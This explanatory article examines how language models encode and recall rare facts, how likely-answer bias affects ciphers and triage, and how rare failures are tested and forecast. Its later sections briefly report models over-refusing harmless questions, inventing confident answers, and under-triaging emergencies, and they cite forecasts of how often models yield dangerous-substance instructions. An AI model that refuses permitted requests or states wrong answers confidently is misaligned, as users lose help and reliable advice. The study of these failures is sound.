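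The researchers did not let models think when testing encoding, because a model that thinks might work out a fact it had never stored. They tested recall with and without thinking, and call recall without thinking "direct". GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all facts without thinking, and 11 to 12 per cent with thinking.

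The table gives the results for Gemini-3-Pro. Popular facts come from the most-viewed fifth of pages, and rare facts from the least-viewed fifth.

| | Rare facts | Popular facts | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Recalled directly, as a share of encoded facts | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |
| Recalled directly or with thinking, as a share of encoded facts | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

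Out of 100 rare facts, the model had therefore failed to encode about 5 and had encoded about 35 others that it could not recall directly. With thinking, it recalled more than half of those 35.

Some of the contrast between encoding and recall comes from the way Calderon and colleagues define them. A model needs one success in two tries to show encoding, but four in four to show recall. Suppose that a model passes questions about popular facts with probability 0.96 and questions about rare ones with probability 0.90, whether or not it sees the article, and that the results are independent. It would then show encoding for 99.8 per cent of popular facts and 99.0 per cent of rare ones (1 − 0.1² = 0.99), and recall for 85 and 66 per cent (0.9⁴ = 0.66). These recall figures are close to those in the table, although the hypothetical model is as likely to pass a recall question as an encoding question.

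This effect is smaller in practice because a model tends to pass or fail the questions about one fact together. A fairer comparison uses only the two questions that ask for the same answer as the encoding tasks. GPT-5 passed both on 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, so it still failed on about one fact in six when the article's text was removed. Requiring it to pass both questions also slightly favours encoding. The evidence for a recall problem is good, but the percentages overstate its size.

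### Asking in the other direction

Calderon and colleagues call a question direct if its answer is the name that comes later in the Wikipedia article, and reverse if its answer is the name that comes first. If the article names a band and then its bassist, for example, a question asking for the band is reverse. GPT-5 passed the reverse questions on 74 per cent of the facts it had encoded, nearly nine percentage points lower than for the direct ones. In 2024, Lukas Berglund and colleagues documented a stronger version of this failure, which they named the reversal curse. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer "A" when asked what B is.

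The way models train makes such a failure likely. Predicting the words of the article raises the probability of "Bobby Paterson" after a passage about Love and Money. It does not directly raise the probability of "Love and Money" after a passage about Paterson. The two probabilities are connected by Bayes' rule,

P(band | bassist) = P(bassist | band) × P(band) / P(bassist),

so a program that kept all its probabilities consistent would learn one direction from the other. Nothing in next-word training enforces that consistency.

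Calderon and colleagues argue that models store the link in both directions, because the gap nearly vanished when the models could choose from four possible answers. Nine of the 13 models then did better on reverse questions than on direct ones. But a model can answer a multiple-choice question by using the link in its original direction. If "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can go from the band to its bassist, as in the article, and check that the name matches. The result shows that models can use the link once they have the right candidate, but not that they store it in both directions.

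The wording of the question mattered less than its direction. In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates between questions worded like the article and conversational ones. The tests compared overall rates, so a model could still have gotten individual facts right in one wording and wrong in the other.

The wording of the training text seems to matter more. In experiments with made-up biographies, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that models answered questions about a person far more reliably if the training text had stated the facts in varied ways. A model trained on a single wording could memorise the biography and still fail the questions. This could explain the results for WikiProfile's rare facts. Hundreds of writers describe a famous band in different words, some starting from the band and others from its members, while an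 obscure band may have one short article and a few copies of it. Facts that appear more often are usually also worded in more ways, so page views cannot separate the effects of frequency and variety.

### How thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking before answering helps language models recall simple facts, such as a bassist's name, even though this requires no step-by-step reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*, using models that can answer with thinking switched on or off. They tested the models on two sets of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, nearly all of which need only one fact. Thinking helped even when the researchers gave a model up to 100 attempts at each question and counted it as successful if any attempt was right, so it did more than make already likely answers slightly more likely.

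One reason thinking helps is that a model computes something for every token it generates or reads, so more tokens mean more computation before the answer, whatever the thinking contains. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length itself mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

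The other cause is that a model's thinking often mentions related facts, which make the right answer easier to produce. The researchers call this factual priming. When they asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from that thinking, removed the statement that gave the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking off, and it again answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

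Across the two sets of questions, such lists of facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking when the model had many attempts. With a single attempt, the filler may account for more of the benefit. Gekhman and colleagues separately calculated the model's accuracy with ordinary thinking as 27.9 and 56.9 per cent, a point or two above its accuracy with the filler. If the two sets of figures are comparable, related facts matter mainly for answers the model would otherwise almost never produce.

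Priming is risky because the model supplies the related facts itself and may invent them. Gekhman and colleagues had the same model check each fact separately, with access to web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4 per cent of the time when every checked fact was true and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

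Hard questions probably lead models both to invent false facts and to answer wrongly, which would produce such a gap even if the false facts did no harm. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with a false fact still did worse, but the difference was much smaller than in the overall figures. This comparison still doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because both could result from an earlier mistake in the same attempt.

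Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent. Checking those facts with web searches may offer a developer no advantage over searching for the answer directly. Gekhman and colleagues suggest using the finding in training instead, by rewarding thinking that contains correct facts.

Results from WikiProfile suggest that thinking mainly helps models retrieve facts they have already encoded. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. Thinking made correct answers less consistent in the small Gemma 3 models, which the researchers had only instructed to reason step by step.

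### What remains of the quintillion-parameter estimate

Kandpal and colleagues extended a line through the scores of the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on rare facts. Storing that many parameters at two bytes each would take two million terabytes, so it is safe to assume that Gemini-3-Pro is far smaller. Yet it had encoded 94.5 per cent of WikiProfile's rare facts. Thinking raised its recall of the rare facts it had encoded by 20 points without adding parameters, and the estimate from BLOOM's scores does not account for this kind of gain.

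Kandpal and colleagues may still have read their models correctly. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded and could not state fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. Missing knowledge was the main problem in the small models, and increasing their size reduced it. As the models grew, more of their errors came from failed recall, so an estimate that treats every wrong answer as knowledge the model failed to store becomes less useful for larger models.

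WikiProfile does not supply a corrected figure either, because its questions are different and its rare facts may not be very rare. A fact counts as rare if its page was among the least-viewed fifth of those in the sample. Every fact appears in the opening paragraph of an English Wikipedia article, a source that developers favour and other websites copy. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models were likely to have encoded, and discarded a fact if a web search turned up more than one answer to any of its questions. An unusual drug reaction described in two case reports would be much rarer, and a model may never have encoded it.

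### Common sense about obscure people

Some questions need both a fact and a little reasoning. In *CoLoTa*, Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025) rewrote 3,300 such questions and claims from existing tests, replacing famous people and places with obscure ones. One original question was whether François Mitterrand and Barack Obama could have met while both were president. The rewritten version is whether Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi could have met while both were council members. Both versions require comparing dates, but Toroghi and colleagues report that models including OpenAI's o1 made many more errors on the rewritten questions.

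They describe these as failures of both reasoning and knowledge, but the questions do not include the dates. A model that doesn't know when Raggi was a councillor can't compare her dates with anyone else's, however well it reasons. Testing the reasoning requires a task in which the question supplies all the necessary information and only the probability of the answer changes.

### A cipher with likely and unlikely answers

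McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) built such tasks in *Embers of Autoregression*. One task uses rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People use it on web forums to hide spoilers. To decode a message, one moves every letter back 13 places, whether or not the message makes sense.

GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, but only 13 per cent of improbable versions of them. Researchers made these versions by replacing some of the words and shuffling most of the result, which gave sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 correctly decoded "First, she just posted to her Instagram story." When the encoded sentence was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", it answered "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users", replacing an odd name with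 a more familiar one and "Copyright" with a different word.

McCoy and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output, given the input, is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

For a cipher, the first factor is zero for every sentence except the right one, so the second should have no effect. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some probability to wrong readings, so its answer also depends on how likely each reading is as English. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models carried out this calculation, not that they actually do.

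A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the coded message has a probability of 0.9 under the right reading, and there is one wrong reading. The table gives the probability of the right answer.

| Probability of the coded message under the wrong reading | Both readings equally likely as English | Wrong reading 1,000 times likelier as English |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 8% |
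| 0.0001 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

A model with the abilities in the first row looks almost perfect on ordinary sentences and nearly always fails on strange ones. The difference shrinks as the model learns the cipher better, but it disappears only when the model's decoding leaves no uncertainty about the letters.

How common a task is also affects accuracy. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of ordinary sentences when the letters had been shifted by one place and 76 per cent when they had been shifted by three, as in Julius Caesar's cipher, but only 2 per cent when they had been shifted by two. Anyone who can shift letters by one and by three places can also shift them by two, but web text seldom contains examples of that shift. GPT-4 also sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse order, which web text mentions about 150 times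 less often. Lists of numbers serve as a control because both orders are about equally common in text, and on these GPT-4 scored 82 and 80 per cent.

It is debatable whether GPT-4 had the skill and failed to use it. Its knowledge of English helps with likely sentences as much as it hurts with unlikely ones, because a partly decoded sentence may be easy to complete. GPT-4 was probably worse at decoding letters than its 51 per cent on likely sentences suggests, and better than its 13 per cent on unlikely ones suggests. Testing it only on ordinary sentences would therefore make it seem more skilled at the cipher than it was. All these results come from 2023 and from answers given without thinking first. The altered reasoning tasks in the section on causes and correlations showed a similar weakness in models of that period.

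### The same tasks with a model that thinks

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on o1. The model's accuracy at decoding cipher messages ranged from 92 per cent for the most probable sentences to 47 per cent for the least probable. The 47 per cent is well above GPT-4's 13 per cent, but the probability of the answer still made a large difference.

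For o1, the effect of task rarity had mostly disappeared. GPT-4 had formed 76 per cent of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words and 3 per cent from the second letters, compared with 100 and 99.9 per cent for o1. Such high scores could hide a remaining difference, so McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 again sorted better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the encoded sentences were improbable, it decoded a cipher with a shift of 13 better than one with the rarer shift of 12.

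OpenAI reveals how many tokens o1 uses for thinking, which provides a second measure of difficulty besides accuracy. The model used more thinking tokens when the right answer was improbable. It also used far more to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although its accuracy was practically the same. This difference could matter to a developer who limits how long a model may think, since the limit would cut off the unusual cases first.

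The o1 preview is two years old, so its scores are a poor guide to how often a 2026 model makes these errors. If the Bayesian argument is right, the errors should become rarer as models get more reliable at the steps of a task, and the remaining ones should lean towards likely text. For ciphers, a simpler solution is to run a short program, which decodes every sentence equally well because, as McCoy and colleagues note, executing Python code involves no judgement about probability. That works for tasks with an exact procedure, but nobody can write such a program to judge whether a patient's odd description of a pain deserves attention.

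### Grammar survives rare words

Some skills hold up on unusual material. White and Arase, in *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, tested grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Irene hired that man" and "Irene hired those man". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They then replaced ordinary words with rarer ones, so this pair became "Irene revitalized that procurator" and "Irene revitalized those procurator". The table gives the share of pairs that four open models got right. The frequencies in it are for the base forms of the replacement words.

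| Sentences | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.4% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 81.8% |
| Common replacements (4,000 to 100,000 per billion words) | 73.8% | 72.7% | 72.5% | 75.3% |
| Rare replacements (160 to 1,000) | 72.8% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 75.6% |
| Very rare replacements (16 to 100) | 71.9% | 70.5% | 70.8% | 74.9% |

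Using very rare words instead of common ones lowered scores by at most 2.2 points. Replacing the original words with other common words lowered scores by about three times as much or more, probably because the new combinations made less sense. As with the cow on the beach, unusual combinations of common things caused more trouble than rare things did.

The test makes the models look robust in one respect, because both sentences in a pair contain the rare word and most of the drop in probability it causes cancels out when they are compared. The remaining difference depends on whether the model knows how the word behaves. Scores fell most, by 3.6 points on average, on agreement between words like "that" and the noun after them, where the model has to know whether the noun is singular. Scores on agreement between subject and verb did not fall.

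*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) found a much steeper decline. The study tested 16 small models, half trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million, and counted how often each word occurred in the training text. One test of word meaning swapped words between sentences, as in "The boat is sleeping on the mat". On this test, the models trained on 10 million words were 32 points less accurate for the rarest words than for the most frequent. The gap was 20 points on a test of word forms (such as "sleep" for "sleeping") and 13 points on a test of agreement. The models scored above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even for words that occurred only once in their training text.

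The two studies agree that grammar holds up better than meaning, and the difference in the size of their effects is less of a conflict than it seems, because their rare words were not equally rare. A word that occurs 16 times per billion words appears about 16,000 times in a trillion words of text, and large models train on trillions. White and Arase's very rare words were rare in English but probably appeared many times in their models' training text, whereas the rarest words in *LongTail-Swap* occurred only once in training, and some word forms in its grammar tests never occurred. The small models also handled words with a given number of occurrences better if they had trained on the larger collection, presumably because they processed the surrounding text better.

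Context also helped with the rarest words. Algayres and colleagues preceded each test sentence with a sentence from the training text that contained the word being tested. This raised accuracy on the test of meaning by about five points on average for words that had occurred fewer than eight times, but usually lowered it for common words.

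## Why rare dangerous cases are easy to miss

Dangerous cases are often rarer than the harmless ones they resemble, and training pulls a model towards cues that fit common cases. This suggests that models will miss rare dangers more than anything else, though some parts of the argument are stronger than others. Poor learning is also not the only cause, since even a model that gets every probability right can miss dangerous cases.

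### The likeliest answer and the cost of a miss

Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a warning sign appears in 80 per cent of dangerous cases and 5 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous and 80 of those have the sign. So do 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Therefore

P(dangerous | sign) = 80 / (80 + 4,995) = 1.6 per cent.

The sign is 16 times as common in dangerous cases as in harmless ones, but harmless cases outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1. "Harmless" is therefore the most likely answer even when the sign is present, and a model that always gives the most likely answer will answer "harmless" with or without the sign.

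Whether this is a good answer depends on the costs. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a missed danger C units. Escalating a case with probability P of danger, for instance by telling the user to get help at once, costs less on average than reassurance if

P × C > 1 − P, or P > 1/(1 + C).

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold for escalating is 0.1 per cent, and a case with the sign is well above it. Escalating such a case is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 62 times as bad as a false alarm. The table compares three rules over the 100,000 cases.

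| Rule | Correct answers | Missed dangers | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 99.9% | 100 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Escalate if the sign is present | 95.0% | 20 | 4,995 | 24,995 |
| Always escalate | 0.1% | 0 | 99,900 | 99,900 |

The most accurate rule also causes the most harm, so a developer who chose between models by accuracy alone would pick the wrong one. The uniform penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose would not correct this.

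A wrong answer of "harmless" is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned about the danger. A model that estimates a 1.6 per cent chance of danger and a model that has never encountered the danger both answer "harmless". Asking for a probability, or stating in the prompt how harmful a miss would be, can help distinguish them. If the model then escalates only the cases with the sign, it had learned what the sign indicates but applied the wrong decision rule.

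Real advice has to cover many dangers at once, which makes false alarms a bigger problem than the table shows. With 20 dangers, each with its own sign that appears independently in 5 per cent of harmless cases, 64 per cent of harmless cases would have at least one sign. People who received that many alarms would soon stop acting on them, so keeping alarms useful means missing some dangerous cases.

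### When the familiar sign is missing

Escalating every case with the sign still misses 20 of the 100 dangerous cases, and those 20 may not be a random sample. Suppose that 80 of the dangerous cases are typical and show the sign 95 per cent of the time, while the other 20 are atypical and show it 20 per cent of the time. The sign still appears in 80 per cent of dangerous cases, but 16 of the 20 missed cases are atypical.

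The absence of the sign also lowers the probability of danger to 20/(20 + 94,905), or 0.02 per cent, a fifth of the base rate. If there is no other information, reassurance is the right decision even when a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The model has failed only if something else in the case pointed to the danger.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes an X-ray program that probably failed in this way. The program was used to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a tube called a chest drain, and 80 per cent of the pneumothorax scans in the test showed one. The program's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. It therefore did worst on the patients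 who most needed the diagnosis, because patients with a drain are already being treated and an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening.

The drain may not explain the whole gap, because doctors often leave a small pneumothorax undrained, and small ones are harder to see. Some of the missed cases may also have been less urgent than "untreated" suggests.

The same paper also shows that rarity alone does not make a group difficult. In the table, sensitivity is the share of real cases that a program finds.

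| Task | Group | Share of cases | Result for the group | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures | Subtle fractures | 6% | 90.0% sensitivity | 98.1% |
| Hip fractures | Cervical fractures (in the neck of the thigh bone) | 13% | 91.1% sensitivity | 98.1% |
| Hip fractures | Subtrochanteric fractures (lower down the bone) | 5% | 95.7% sensitivity | 98.1% |
| Abnormal bones and joints | Metal hardware | 11% | AUC 0.98 | 0.91 |
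| Abnormal bones and joints | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | AUC 0.76 | 0.91 |

Subtrochanteric fractures were rarer than cervical ones, but the program detected a larger share of them, though this figure is imprecise because there were only 29 cases. In the bone and joint images, metal hardware was uncommon but easy to detect, presumably because metal stands out on an X-ray. Degenerative disease was common but hard to detect. The original labels had marked only 60 per cent of its cases as abnormal, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings they consider unimportant. The bone and joint program therefore did worst on a common condition that is seldom urgent, the opposite of what we would expect if rare, dangerous cases were the easiest to miss.

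### Errors that raise no alarm

A model could pass an unusual case to a person when it is unsure of its answer. This safeguard works only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this still holds when a misleading cue causes the error.

In one experiment, researchers invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers trained small models on part of this population and tested several detectors of false answers, which used the probabilities of the model's words, its attention patterns or its internal activity. Some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information, but most failed when ρ was 0.9. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar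 people also worked less well as ρ rose, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

A model's confidence is little help in spotting these cases. Suppose that ρ is 0.9 and there are 100 cities. A calibrated model given only a stranger's surname should assign the usual city a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/100, or 90.1 per cent. It will be right about nine times in ten and equally confident when it is wrong. A detector could still be useful if it flagged answers that the model had inferred instead of remembered, but a strong cue makes inferred and remembered answers look alike. Wang and colleagues prove that, within a simplified class of models, those that fit all their training examples and generalise well stay confident about new cases wherever the cue is strong, so a fixed confidence threshold cannot catch the exceptions.

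In real models, the strength of each cue is unknown. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how much the Wikipedia articles mentioning a question's subject overlap with those mentioning the subject of the model's answer. On two open models with 20 and 30 billion parameters, most detectors did barely better than chance on the answers with the most overlap. For GPT-5, the team measured only its stated confidence and how often ten attempts agreed, and both rose with the overlap. Overlap is a rough proxy for a shortcut. A wrong answer that shares many articles with the question may be a near miss, such as a colleague of the right person, and near misses are hard to detect whatever caused them.

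*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a widely used model that runs on people's own devices and found that the model's confident errors looked just like its confident correct answers. Only comparing several attempts at the same question separated them. This check catches errors that vary between attempts, so it should work less well on errors caused by a strong cue, which is present every time.

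### Groups that nobody listed

If the model doesn't flag an error and the user doesn't notice it, testing has to reveal it. Average scores can hide such errors when a single label, such as "pneumothorax", covers several groups that differ in ways nobody recorded, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call hidden stratification. The hip program missed only about 12 of 643 fractures overall, but about 7 of those 12 were cervical fractures, which made up just 13 per cent of the cases.

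Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups, so that developers can measure worst-group accuracy. A specialist can list important groups in advance, but will miss any they did not think of. A specialist can also look for a pattern in the program's errors, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing chest drains. The third way is to have an algorithm cluster cases by the program's internal activity, and then compare the clusters' error rates. For pneumothorax, 17 per cent of the scans in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84 per cent in the low-error cluster. For the bone images, the clusters hardly separated the known groups.

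The problem remains open. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that methods for protecting the worst-performing group usually assume that developers can identify the groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a difficulty with finding groups by clustering a network's internal activity. Training tends to make networks discard variation irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how hospitals take their images, so the clusters may not show that variation even when it causes errors.

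### What a clean test can show

A test that includes every group may still be too small to reveal rare failures. Suppose a system fails on average once in 10,000 uses. Over ten million uses, it would fail about 1,000 times, but a test of 1,000 typical uses would have about a 90 per cent chance of showing no failures.

How high could the failure rate be if a test finds no failures? Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a simple formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval:

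p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n, for n above 30.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the system with ten million uses.

| Tests, all without a failure | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in ten million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.3% | 30,000 |
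| 10,000 | 37% | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% | 1,000 |

The limit is an upper bound, so the true failure rate may be far lower. But bringing the limit down to one failure in ten million uses would take 30 million tests without a failure.

Random testing is especially inefficient for rare dangers. If 1 use in 1,000 involves a dangerous case, 10,000 random tests will include only about ten. If the model misses none of those ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Developers can get a much lower limit by collecting dangerous cases on purpose. If the model misses none of 1,000 collected cases, the limit falls to 0.3 per cent, or 30 misses among the 10,000 dangerous cases in ten million uses. This limit holds only if the collection resembles the dangerous cases that arise in real use, including the atypical ones. A thousand rewordings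 of one textbook case would not support it, because they are far from independent trials.

The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If testers notice only a share d of failures, the upper limit becomes 3/(nd). If they notice one in five, a test of 1,000 cases with no recorded failures is compatible with a failure rate as high as 1.5 per cent. The share is more likely to be low when a model states its errors confidently.

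Language models can also answer the same prompt differently each time, which complicates testing. Testing each of many representative prompts once gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, but it does not show whether the failures are spread thinly over all the prompts or concentrated in a few. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that all the models it tested sometimes failed on repeated attempts, but its conclusion that testing each prompt once systematically underestimates risk is too strong. The number of failures also depends on the definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports results under three definitions, the narrowest covering only harmful answers and the broadest including gibberish.

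### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used differences between prompts to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. For each prompt they measured the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. The riskiest prompt in a large sample tends to be riskier than the riskiest in a small one. They convert each probability to a score,

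ψ = −log(−log p),

and find that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest prompt in 100 fails with probability 10<sup>−6</sup> and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4 in size. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then fail about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in a million about once in 15.

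Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. For the riskiest prompt, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34 per cent were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore more useful for warning of a risk than for estimating it precisely.

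Small risks add up across many prompts, even when no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

In the experiments, the forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude, and the test prompts came from the same source as the later ones. If atypical cases are missing from the sample, a line fitted to the typical ones may badly underestimate the risk.

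Another approach estimates the probability of a rare output for one prompt. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used importance sampling, which deliberately generates the rare outputs more often and then corrects for having done so. Each output counts in proportion to

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the biased sampler.

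Suppose the biased sampler produces the event one time in ten, and each of those outputs is 100,000 times more likely under the sampler than under the original model. The event's estimated probability under the original model is then 0.1 × 1/100,000, or one in a million.

Dorman and colleagues estimated how often a very small model that writes children's stories produces text that is hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the change by a rule that favoured harder text. With about 400 million tokens for each method, this found outputs orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling did. They think their estimates for the rarest outputs are probably of the right order of magnitude, though longer runs could change them substantially.

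Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate how often a model fails without building a biased sampler. They generate many answers at once, pause at intervals, and copy the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in failure while dropping some of the others. Each answer has a weight, and copies split the weight of the original so that copying doesn't inflate the estimate. Suppose that 2 of 100 unfinished answers look risky and together carry 2 per cent of the total weight. After copying, there are 50 risky answers, each with a weight of 0.0004. If five of those end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2 per cent. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased even when the method picks out risky answers badly, although bad choices make it less precise.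 They report that the method is more efficient than ordinary sampling on safety tasks, with both small and large models.

These sampling methods need a program that can score how close an output is to failure. A formula based on word and sentence length can do this when the failure is text that is hard to read. Recognising that an answer has overlooked a danger is much harder, particularly for a scoring model that relies on the same cues as the model under test.

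### Dangers that models over-call

Training text can also make a model overestimate danger. A model that took its base rates from web text would exaggerate the frequency of dramatic dangers such as plane crashes, because of the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme measured. In the example at the start of this section, the odds that a case with the sign is dangerous are 80 to 4,995. If the model inflated those odds 62-fold, it would rate such a case about as likely to be dangerous as harmless. If it inflated them 200-fold, its estimate of the probability of danger would rise from 1.6 to 76 per cent. A model may correct for this if it has also learned the accident statistics, so the calculation shows only how large the effect could be.

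Later training can add to the false alarms. Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that heavy instruction tuning makes models refuse obscure but harmless questions on safety grounds. The model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* both invented answers where caution was appropriate and refused where it was not. More caution would have reduced the invented answers but increased the needless refusals. Caution can also depend on a shortcut. A model that has learned to be careful around violent words might refuse to explain how to kill a stuck computer program, yet reassure someone who describes a real emergency in mild language.

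A large amount of text about a danger helps a language model most when the case resembles that text. For example, people have written a great deal about carbon monoxide poisoning, and most of it names the gas. Someone whose boiler is leaking carbon monoxide can't smell it and may report only that the whole family has a headache, which sounds like flu. The question then lacks the most useful cue, the name of the gas.

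Models seem especially likely to miss a danger when the case lacks its usual sign and resembles something common and harmless. If the danger is also rare, a model that picks the most likely answer without considering the harm of a miss is even more likely to overlook it. Confidence checks and average scores are also less likely to reveal such errors. One way to test this claim is to describe the same danger with and without its usual sign, then describe a rarer danger with its own usual sign, and compare how much each change affects the model's answers. If rarity were the main problem, switching to the rarer danger would cause more misses than removing the sign.

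## Evidence from medical triage and rare diseases

Medicine allows a partial check of this claim because doctors can determine in advance how urgent a case is or which disease a patient has. Researchers can then count a model's misses and test whether they are more common in cases that are rare, are dangerous or present atypically.

### ChatGPT Health and 960 requests for advice

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public. Within weeks, about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days after the launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added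 measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. They presented each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to a doctor.

Each of the 960 requests asked for a short explanation and one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors had independently used clinical guidelines to set the right level for each case, and they agreed closely. For half of the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half, which had a single right answer. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than a patient needs, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than needed.

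| Right advice | Scenarios | Responses | Right | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

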